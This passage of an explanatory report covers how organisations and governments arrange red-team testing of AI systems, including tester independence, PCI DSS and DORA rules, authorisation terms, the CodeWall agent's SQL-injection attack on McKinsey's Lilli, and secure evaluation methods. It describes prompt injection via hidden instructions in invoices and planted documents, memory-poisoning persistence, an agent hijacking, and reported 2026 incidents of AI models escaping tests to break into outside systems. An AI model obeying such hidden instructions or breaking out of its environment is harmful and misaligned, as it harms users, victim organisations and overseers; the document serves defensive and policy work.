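Independent testers can miss vulnerabilities too. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a red team's assumptions limit which vulnerabilities it can identify, and its tools limit what it can try. For example, specialists in web security might test the assistant's login page thoroughly but never think of hiding an instruction in an invoice. A second team therefore helps only if it thinks differently from the first.

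Builders can reply that they know the system and can test it quickly. They know which tools the assistant can call and whether somebody has recently changed the chat template. Such knowledge makes attacks stronger, as it did when Nasr and colleagues attacked the MELON defence, but builders can share it in documents and meetings while somebody else runs the test. Their speed advantage remains, because a developer can repeat a scan within an hour of editing the system prompt, while a contractor may still be waiting for a signed contract.

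Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, proposes in its red-teaming guide that the person who plans the attacks must be independent of the manager responsible for developing the system. The manager still takes part throughout by supplying information, assessing the effect on the business and planning fixes.

Senior management approves the exercise, but the development manager then allocates the budget, assigns the staff and may hire the outside testers. This weakens the arrangement because the manager can limit what the testers find by giving them two days instead of ten. Somebody else at the insurer, such as its head of risk, should control the money and the time.

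### Three other candidates

A central security team already has scanners, test accounts and access to logs. It also sees every department's systems. If it finds that the claims assistant obeys instructions hidden in invoices, it can check the HR assistant for the same weakness the next day.

A security team may lack the right skills to test an AI model. Promptfoo quotes NIST as linking the quality of AI red-teaming to the team's background and expertise, and a firewall specialist may not notice that the judge scoring the tests is counting refusals as successful attacks. The team may also have built part of what it is testing. If it configured the assistant's prompt filter, it has an interest in that filter passing, just as the developers have an interest in the rest of the system passing.

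An independent internal team, perhaps one that reports to the head of risk, has no stake in the release or the filter. It gets to know the company's systems over several years, and the test transcripts can stay inside the company. Such a team is expensive, because few organisations have enough work to keep skilled attackers busy all year, and a single tester soon runs out of ideas. Its members also work for the same company as the people whose systems they test, and may hope to work for those people one day.

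A contractor brings experience from other clients and has no stake in whether the assistant launches on schedule. But contractors want to be hired again, so they may soften a report that would embarrass the client or pad a short one with trivial findings. They also see confidential data. Japan AISI recommends a contract that covers confidentiality and security measures, prohibits subcontracting and allows audits where necessary. It also suggests agreeing in advance who is liable if the test causes damage.

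#### Choosing a supplier

OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* aims to help buyers choose outside testers and their tools, and distinguish serious testing from "jailbreak-only" offerings. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, good signs include repeatable attacks over several turns, new findings from tests designed for the client, and people who verify the most serious findings. Bad signs include stock jailbreaks that the supplier passes off as its own work, promises of complete coverage, and severity scores that nobody can explain. A supplier that examines an agent's text but ignores its tool calls will miss the risks that matter most.

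The insurer can check some of this before signing. It can ask for a few sample prompts and search for them in garak's public code. It can also ask the supplier to reproduce an old finding on a demonstration system.

For a private model, the buyer also needs to know how long the supplier keeps prompts and answers, who can read them, and whether they go to another company's model. The OWASP criteria treat self-hosted tools as important for sensitive environments. A supplier that offers only a cloud service may still suit the insurer's help desk, but it would be a poor choice for the HR assistant.

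### Dividing the work

The insurer can divide testing between its builders and its security team. Builders can run a fixed scan after every change to the model, the system prompt or the tools. The security team should choose the probes, the judge and the pass mark, and store them where the builders can read but not edit them. This lets builders keep working quickly but prevents them from changing the test to make the assistant pass.

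Independent testers can do the work that requires more imagination, such as devising adaptive attacks and hidden instructions. They should do it before the first release and after any major change, for example when the assistant gains a tool that sends email. Someone outside the team that built the assistant should decide whether the results are good enough. A company with two AI developers and no security department could have a colleague from another project run the official scan, and occasionally hire a contractor.

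The deeper tests can also improve the routine ones. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on 20 October, sets out eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described a draft of it in July. In the draft's last phase, successful attacks become regression tests, which run automatically when developers change the software.

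For example, if a contractor uses a hidden instruction to get Ilse Varga's salary, the builders would include that attack in every later scan. They might block only the exact wording, though, so the contractor should try several variations when checking the fix.

### Two rules from established security practice

#### Payment cards: PCI DSS

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) covers organisations that handle card data. PCI SSC, the council that maintains it, described version 4.0.1 as current in June 2026, when it invited comments for the next version.

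Under Requirement 11.3.1, reproduced in WithPCI's *11.3.1 Internal vulnerability scans are performed*, an organisation must scan from inside its network at least every three months, fix all high-risk and critical flaws, and scan again to confirm the repairs. The people who scan must be qualified and organisationally independent. They can be employees if they are "reasonably independent" of the system, so a network administrator should not be responsible for scanning the network. The organisation doesn't need a certified assessor.

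If the insurer takes card payments and the standard covers its vLLM server, the rule applies to conventional scans of that server. Young writes in *Vulnerability Management for PCI DSS* that since March 2025 internal scans have had to log in to every system that accepts credentials. The standard defines a vulnerability scan as a search for flaws in applications, operating systems and network devices, so a scan that only sends hostile prompts to a model would probably not meet that definition.

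The principle of independence applies readily to models. Whoever maintains the system prompt shouldn't be responsible for the official scan, though they can run as many other scans as they like.

The rule about repeat scans is harder to apply. One more scan can confirm that a server has a new version of vLLM, but a jailbreak that works once in 1,000 attempts will usually fail on the next attempt even if nobody has fixed it. Confirming that such a rare failure has been fixed therefore takes thousands of attempts. The three-month interval is also too long by itself, because one edit to the system prompt can change the model's behaviour overnight.

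#### Banks and insurers: DORA

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets rules for banks, insurers and other financial firms. It has applied since 17 January 2025 (ECB, 2025). A firm may use its own staff for ordinary security tests if they are independent and the firm prevents conflicts of interest. AFM, the Dutch financial markets regulator, explains that internal testers must have no vested interest in the results. The smallest firms are exempt from this requirement.

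Articles 26 and 27 are stricter. They cover threat-led penetration tests, in which testers imitate likely attackers and attack live systems. Authorities choose the firms that must do this, based on their importance to the financial system and their technical risks. Those firms normally have to run a test at least every three years. The conditions for using their own staff are:

- Banks that EU supervisors classify as "significant" can't use their own staff at all.
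- Other firms need the authority's approval. The authority must also verify that the firm has enough resources and has prevented conflicts of interest.
- The company that researches likely attackers must always come from outside.
- A firm that uses internal testers must hire external ones every three tests. With one test every three years, the outsiders might come only once in nine years.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) requires an internal team to have a leader and at least two other members, all of whom have worked for the firm or its group's technology provider for the past year. A mixed team counts as internal, so a firm can't meet the requirement for external testers by adding one contractor to its own staff. An external team normally needs a manager with five years' experience, two testers with two years each, and at least five references.

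These rules aren't specific to AI models. If an assistant supports what DORA calls a critical or important function, the firm must test it at least once a year. An assistant that helps decide claims could meet that definition, while one that explains how to connect a laptop probably wouldn't. Only large insurers would normally have to run threat-led tests, since the criteria include annual premiums above €1.5 billion.

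The experience requirements cover penetration testing and red-teaming in general, so a team could meet them all without having attacked a language model. A firm that wants its assistant tested has to ask about that experience separately. The active phase of a threat-led test also lasts at least 12 weeks, which is too long for a model that changes every month. Firms outside DORA could still copy the rule that external testers must periodically run the test, because an internal team develops blind spots over time.

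### A workable authorisation

Suppose the insurer hires a contractor to test its HR assistant for three weeks. The authorisation could fit on one page:

| Term | What the insurer writes |
|---|---|
| Owners' consent | Head of HR for the assistant and its documents; head of IT for the servers |
| Scope | All agreed attacks on the staging copy; only permission prompts on the live system; no other models |
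| People and dates | Three named testers, 1 to 19 February 2027; live tests after 18:00 |
| Forbidden | Changing live records, emailing real staff, involving systems outside the scope |
| Notice | Monitoring team receives the dates, test accounts and machine addresses two days ahead |
| Stopping | Duty security manager can disconnect the scanner at any hour; testers must stop when told |
| Transcripts | Testers and two named HR employees only; the final report quotes canaries, not real records |

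Two people sign off on a test because neither has authority over everything it affects. The head of HR can allow questions about personnel files but can't approve extra load on servers that the claims department also uses. Senior managers should be involved in larger exercises. The Commission's regulation requires a firm's management body to approve the scope of a threat-led test.

Builders can run routine scans under a standing authorisation instead of getting a new signature each time. The authorisation can specify the fixed scan, the accounts and the maximum load, and expire after a year. An appendix can list the account and technical privileges that each test needs.

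The rules of engagement, which NeuralTrust's account places in the manual's planning phase, cover the scope, dates and forbidden actions. In the manual's persistence phase, testers examine whether an attack can outlast a single conversation, for example by corrupting an agent's memory, so a contractor who follows the manual will try to make a lasting change. The insurer should take particular care to specify in the rules where that is allowed and who must undo it.

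#### Whether to tell the monitoring team

The monitoring team should know about scans in advance. Otherwise its members may spend a night investigating thousands of hostile prompts and miss a real intruder. Japan AISI also mentions prior notice as a consideration when testing a live system.

Warning the monitoring team would spoil a test of whether it can detect an attack, because the team would be more alert. For this reason, the Commission's regulation keeps defenders unaware of threat-led tests. A small "control team" inside the firm manages the test, learns of any detection, and stops the response from escalating if necessary. The insurer could appoint two people for this, including whoever receives the most serious alerts. Without them, the monitoring team might disconnect the payroll server to stop an attack that was part of the test.

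#### Stopping the test

Under the Commission's regulation, the control team's leader can suspend a test that endangers data, equipment or critical functions. The insurer should also write down specific reasons to stop, such as an email to a real employee, a colleague's medical notes in an answer, or log activity that the testers don't recognise as theirs.

Stopping the scanner may not end the effects of a test. An agent may be halfway through a task, and a planted document with hidden instructions stays in the index until someone removes it. The stop procedure should therefore include pausing the agent and removing the planted documents.

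#### Who reads the transcripts

The regulation restricts information about a threat-led test to people who need it and requires testers to securely delete any passwords and keys they captured. At the insurer, a developer who repairs the HR assistant needs the prompt and a description of the failure, but doesn't need to know what a colleague earns. The access list should also cover the supplier's console, where product administrators may be able to open every result. In Check Point's product, for example, an organisation administrator can see all folders.

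### Legal privilege over the results

A good test leaves a written record of the system's flaws. If somebody later sues the company, the plaintiff's lawyers may use that record to argue that the company knew about a flaw and did nothing. In the United States, attorney-client privilege can keep confidential communications out of court if they were made to get or give legal advice.

Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke think legal privilege would probably cover a red-team test if lawyers directed it to advise on compliance with the law (*Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*). They wrote while President Biden's executive order on AI was still in force, and no court had ruled on the question by then. A company should therefore check later court decisions and the rules in its own country.

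To decide whether a communication is privileged, most US courts ask whether its main purpose was legal or commercial, so copying a lawyer into emails about a routine scan would not make them privileged. Eichen and colleagues recommend two separate tests by different teams. They cite a case about a data breach at the retailer Target, which had run one investigation for business purposes and another under outside lawyers. The court treated the lawyers' investigation as privileged. Lawyers could similarly direct a test of whether a recruitment assistant discriminates against some applicants, while the security team tests the assistant's document permissions as usual.

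Privilege has three drawbacks for security work:

- It doesn't hide the facts. Opposing lawyers can still question employees about what the system does, even if the employees learned it from a privileged report.
- A company can lose the protection by circulating a report too widely inside the organisation. Developers need the details to repair a flaw, so strict secrecy can slow the repair.
- Giving results to a regulator can also end the protection, sometimes for related documents as well. A firm that runs a threat-led test under DORA has to send the authority a summary of the findings, so a firm that is also exposed to US lawsuits needs legal advice before the test begins.

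Eichen and colleagues, writing as members of a law firm, advise companies to hire outside lawyers. Their advice makes sense for tests that answer a legal question. But putting every scan under legal privilege would cost the insurer more and make flaws harder to repair, and a court might still reject the claim of privilege. For ordinary tests, the insurer should assume that a court may one day read the results, and should record who repaired each flaw and when.

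## When outsiders and governments may test a private model

Outsiders sometimes test a private model without the signed authorisation that the insurer's contractor has. In February 2026 CodeWall, a security start-up, used an AI agent to attack Lilli, the consultancy McKinsey's internal assistant, and treated a public disclosure policy as permission.

### How an AI agent got into Lilli

McKinsey's consultants use Lilli to search the firm's research and analyse documents, and they send it more than 500,000 prompts a month. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent started with a domain name and no login. It found public documentation listing more than 200 endpoints, the addresses where Lilli's software accepted requests, and 22 of them did not require a login.

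One of the 22 wrote users' searches to a database. The software handled the search text safely but copied the names of the data fields straight into its database commands, so a stranger could insert their own commands, a decades-old flaw called SQL injection. The database's error messages helped the agent correct each attempt, and after 15 rounds it was receiving live data. The attack took two hours. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that it cost $20 in AI usage.

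CodeWall reported that the agent could access 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. Lilli's system prompts were in the same database, and the agent could have changed them. A real attacker could have used that access to subtly alter the advice Lilli gave every consultant, much as the poisoned chat template did in the NemoClaw demonstration.

CodeWall told McKinsey about the flaws on 1 March, and McKinsey closed the open endpoints the next day. McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability in its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026). It said an investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had found no evidence that CodeWall or any other unauthorised party accessed client data or confidential client information.

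Both accounts could be true. Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, separates what the agent could reach from what it read and what it took away. A query can count 46.5 million messages in a database without retrieving any of them, and CodeWall published no queries or screenshots to show which happened. SmarterX cites a Financial Times report in which a source close to McKinsey said the agent had accessed only the names of files that McKinsey stored elsewhere. But McKinsey's denial covers only client information and does not mention the system prompts, or the employ­ees' search histories that CodeWall says its agent read.

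D'Angelo points out in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that nobody needed to trick the model. A scanner that only sends prompts would therefore have missed the flaw. CodeWall says that McKinsey's own scanners missed it for two years, and that a widely used web scanner it tried for comparison missed it too. This is the best argument for letting outsiders look for flaws, but it doesn't settle whether CodeWall was allowed to.

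### What McKinsey's policy permitted

McKinsey has a disclosure programme on HackerOne, a platform through which organisations receive reports from outside researchers. The programme invites hackers to probe designated systems and lets them publish a finding once McKinsey has fixed it (DHInsights, *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey’s AI platform in two hours*, 2026). Price told The Stack that CodeWall had followed the programme's policy, "which (in our view) counts as explicit authorization".

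Whether McKinsey's disclosure programme covered the attack on Lilli depends on which systems the company had designated. Under HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, each organisation sets the scope and conditions of its own programme. Kiledjian found nothing in CodeWall's post or in independent reporting to confirm that Lilli was in scope. DHInsights treats the attack as part of the programme but doesn't list the designated systems, so the public record doesn't establish whether Lilli was one of them.

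Even if Lilli was in scope, the agent probably went further than it needed to. CodeWall calls its testing "verification-only", with access limited to the minimum needed to confirm each flaw and determine its impact, though determining the impact could justify almost any amount of reading. One employee identifier from the live database was enough to confirm the injection. By CodeWall's own account, the agent then measured the whole database and combined two flaws to read individual employees' search histories.

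McKinsey doesn't seem to have objected. Price said that McKinsey's staff corrected the blog post before publication and agreed on the date. CodeWall asked for safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action, only when it reported the flaws. By then the agent had already been inside the database, and a less friendly company could have refused.

Price had asked an AI model to suggest well-known organisations with public disclosure policies, and it suggested McKinsey. Knowing that an organisation has a policy reveals little about what the policy allows. Oliver Wyman welcomes reports on its *Responsible Disclosure* page but authorises no active testing without prior written approval. BCG's *Responsible Disclosure Program Terms of Use* exclude other companies' systems and data from the safe harbour. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) counted 590 programmes visible to a single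 HackerOne account, so an agent that picks its own targets has many sets of terms it could misread.

The insurer can prevent most of this confusion in its own policy. The policy should state whether the HR assistant and the vLLM server are in scope and whether AI agents may test them unattended. It should also tell researchers to stop testing as soon as they find a real record and to report it.

### What the law protects

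In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and allows victims to sue. In May 2022 the Department of Justice directed federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw. They must also take care to avoid harm and use what they learn mainly to improve security. Looking for flaws in order to extort the owner doesn't qualify.

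The department can change its policy without a vote in Congress, and the policy doesn't stop state prosecutors from bringing charges or companies from suing. It was also written for research into security flaws, so it may not protect a researcher who tests whether a recruitment assistant discriminates. In 2024, researchers also asked the US Copyright Office to extend an exemption for security research to tests of AI bias and other harmful outputs. The office declined, largely because the obstacles they described came from suppliers' terms of service and account bans, which copyright law doesn't control.

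The UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* is stricter. Knowingly accessing a computer without authorisation is an offence, and the Act contains no defence for good-faith research. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, said in December 2025 that the government was looking at adding one, Computer Weekly reported. The proposals that people briefed on them described in May 2026, for The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, were narrow:

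- The defence would cover only the scanning of systems that face the internet.
- Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability, before confirming that it was real.
- They would have to be British nationals with an accreditation that only about 300 people hold, in an industry of nearly 70,000.
- They would have to do the work personally.

CodeWall's test of Lilli would have failed at least the second condition, and probably the fourth. According to The Record, the proposals did not address whether work by an AI agent counts as the researcher's own.

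The government reportedly fears that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. Security professionals reply that owners rarely act on a report without proof that the flaw is real. A rule that allowed researchers to retrieve only one record as proof would partly meet both concerns. On 9 December 2026 the government again promised researchers a defence in its National Cyber Action Plan, but it had not yet published the bill, according to KBY Technologies' *National Cyber Action Plan* (2026). Until Parliament enacts a defence, a researcher in Britain needs the owner's permission.

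#### A safe harbour written for AI

HackerOne introduced a standard form of that permission, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, in January 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026), an organisation that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and not to take legal action. The organisation also grants limited exemptions from its terms of service and supports researchers if a third party pursues a claim over authorised work.

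The safe harbour applies only to AI systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. The insurer could use it to authorise attacks on the fine-tuned model on its own server. If the help desk instead sent its prompts to OpenAI, the insurer could not give researchers permission to attack OpenAI's service.

A company's promise doesn't bind prosecutors. But the main offence in both countries depends on the access being unauthorised, so clear permission in advance removes most of the basis for a charge. Permission given afterwards, as in CodeWall's case, offers much weaker protection.

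### Who may test an unreleased model

When only an AI developer's staff can reach a model, outsiders can test it only if the developer gives them access, voluntarily or because the law requires it. A disclosure policy is little help without that access.

#### By invitation

Most outside testing before release happens by invitation. Developers give early access to government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, and to evaluators they hire, such as Irregular. The developer chooses the model version, the tools and the number of days. For example, Charnock and colleagues reported that evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

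Invited testers can still find important flaws. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it had given the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. The centre's staff found two security flaws that OpenAI's engineers had first thought useless to an attacker. The staff combined these flaws with a hijacking attack on the model and gained control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Specialists who knew only software or only language models might have missed that combination.

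#### By law in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Articles 91 and 92 allow it to proceed in stages:

1. The AI Office requests documents and other information from the developer.
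2. It can hold a "structured dialogue" about the developer's internal tests and safeguards before it requests access to the model.
3. If the information is not enough to judge whether the developer complies, the AI Office can evaluate the model. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.
4. It requests access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools", including source code. The request must give reasons and a deadline. The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the tests.
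5. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 92's wording is broad enough to include white-box tests, but it doesn't specify what level of access is required. It is also unclear whether the power covers unreleased models, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

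#### In the United States

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the legal publication Lawfare argued in October that a licensing system existed in practice. In June the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July. After that, developers may not feel free to decline a voluntary test. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, which makes it hard for anyone else to know what a successful test would mean.

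Illinois has chosen independent auditors over government testers. From 2028, state law will require large developers of the most advanced models to have an audit every year. The firm Morrison Foerster describes the law as the first of its kind in any state. An audit may not involve testing the model, since auditors can check whether a company followed its own procedures without sending the model any prompts.

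| Route | Who examines the model or developer | When | Can the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation | Government institutes and hired evaluators | Usually shortly before release | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission or experts it appoints | When information falls short, or to investigate a systemic risk | Only at the risk of a fine |
| US framework | The federal government | Up to 30 days before release | Formally, yes |
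| Illinois law | Independent auditors | Every year from 2028 | No |

### The first dispute over the EU's powers

The Commission's first big case concerns the escapes of summer 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the inquiry on 14 October. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had volunteered documents, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the Commission's first requests to leading developers covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

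Bloomberg reported on 4 December, citing unnamed sources, that formal investigations could begin in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission would not confirm this. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission is still at the first of the stages above.

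The companies may have a good legal defence. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so several lawyers think the Act doesn't apply to them.

The Commission has at least three possible replies. First, Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use. Bloomberg's sources suggested a similar approach, treating the escapes as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Second, the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its main training run, long before release. Third, the exclusion would not cover any model already on the market at the time of the test.

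A fourth reply is that the exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which could include activity on Hugging Face's servers. This reply looks weaker because the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, and nobody planned for these models to leave the laboratory.

The lawyers' reading fits the text better for the testing itself, but the Commission's case is stronger if it concentrates on how the companies assessed and contained the risk. If the exclusion protects everything before release, the Commission may also be unable, in later cases, to demand access to a model while the developer is testing it with its safeguards off, even though those tests can harm people outside the company.

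### The case for outside access, and the objections

Brundage and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the public has no reliable way to check developers' claims about safety and security. Publishing more won't fully solve this, because some of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. They propose that independent auditors see the confidential material under secure conditions, check the developer's claims against it and publish their conclusions.

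Their proposal has four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification using methods that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditors. These levels rate how much confidence an audit can justify, whereas Charnock and colleagues' AL1 to AL3 rate what a tester receives.

The summer's escapes are a reason to examine the whole company as well as the model. An auditor who inspected Anthropic's test network might have quickly found that the test environment was connected to the internet, which evaluators could have missed even after a month of questioning the model.

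Developers' most serious objection is that the model could be stolen. Someone who copies a model's weights can train away its refusals and run it indefinitely, and the developer cannot recall the copy. Every outside organisation that holds the weights is another place they could be stolen from, and an evaluator with 20 staff is unlikely to protect them as well as a large AI company can.

A tester can also leak secrets without copying the weights file. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the final layer of two older OpenAI models from token probabilities available through the company's public interface, at a cost of less than $20. That layer is a small fraction of a model, and OpenAI has since changed its interface, but white-box tests give testers far more detailed numbers than that interface did.

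Outside testing is also expensive. Charnock and colleagues' minimum is 20 business days, during which the developer's engineers have to answer questions and its processors run someone else's experiments. If a rival releases a similar model in the meantime, the delay may cost much more than the test. Working with outsiders also leaves more room for misunderstandings, like the one between Anthropic and Irregular.

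These objections apply most strongly to giving evaluators a copy of the weights. They apply less strongly to access on the developer's own terms and machines, because no additional copy has to leave the developer's premises. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, start from the view that evaluators need to examine a model's internals to uncover hidden risks, and look at how they could do so remotely while protecting both sides' secrets. The evaluators' secrets include their test questions, since a developer that sees them in advance can train the model to pass.

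### Three ways to test without taking the weights away

#### On the developer's premises

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether further training would restore dangerous knowledge that a developer has tried to remove from its new model. The simplest arrangement is for the evaluator's staff to visit:

1. The developer checks the visitors' identities and gives them a room with machines that have no outside connection.
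2. The visitors bring their tests as files, which the developer scans for malware.
3. They train a copy of the model and question it.
4. Both sides review the results, and the visitors leave with only what they have agreed to release.

The weights stay in place, and the visitors can change their plans as they learn more. But the developer's administrators may be able to read the test questions from the machines. The review in the last step also gives the developer a chance to withhold embarrassing findings. The contract should therefore limit the developer's objections to specific secrets, such as the design of the model, and let an independent person settle disputes.

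#### Inside an enclave

A secure enclave is a part of a computer whose processor keeps the contents of memory encrypted, so that even the machine's administrator cannot read them. It can keep the developer's weights and the evaluator's questions secret from each other:

1. Both sides inspect the program that will run the test and agree on what it may output, for example one success rate for each type of attack.
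2. The enclave loads the program. The processor signs a statement containing the program's checksum, a process called attestation.
3. Each side verifies the signature and the checksum. The developer then sends the key that unlocks the encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends the key for the questions.
4. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed output.
5. The enclave shuts down and deletes both keys.

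This works well for a fixed set of questions but less well for an adaptive attack, because a tester who can't see the model's answers can't follow up on hints in them. The agreed program could include an attacker model, but that model would have to do all the adapting.

An enclave's security also depends on its hardware. In *TEE.fail* (2025), researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company attached a device costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's enclaves. The attack requires physical access to the server, so keeping the enclave in the developer's data centre puts the evaluator's questions at greater risk, while keeping it in the evaluator's office puts the model's weights at greater risk.

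#### Through a white-box interface

An interface can let an evaluator run experiments on a model's internals while the model stays on the developer's servers. To test for suppressed knowledge, the evaluator could proceed like this:

1. The evaluator sends 128 training examples and asks for 16 training steps, as many as any fine-tuning attack in Che and colleagues' study used.
2. The developer's server checks that the request is on a list of permitted operations.
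3. It trains a temporary copy of the model.
4. The evaluator sends questions to the copy and reads its answers.
5. The server records the session and deletes the copy.

Another permitted operation could return the model's internal activity at a chosen layer, so the evaluator can look for signs of a backdoor. The evaluator does not receive the weights in either case.

The developer can slow theft by limiting how much data leaves. A model with a trillion weights, stored in 16 bits each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. If the interface can send out no more than 10 gigabytes a day, copying the file would take 200 days. The limit is less useful against the kind of reconstruction that Carlini and colleagues demonstrated, because it works from ordinary results. The interface should therefore return summaries where they are enough, such as a single score from a backdoor detector, and the developer should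 watch for requests that seem designed to reconstruct the model.

An evaluator using the interface cannot see which model is answering, and must trust the developer not to connect a safer version by mistake or on purpose. Attestation can also help with this, if the server proves which weights file it has loaded by signing the file's checksum. The evaluator can keep that checksum and ask for another when the model goes on sale. If the two differ, the developer has changed the model since the test and should explain what it changed.
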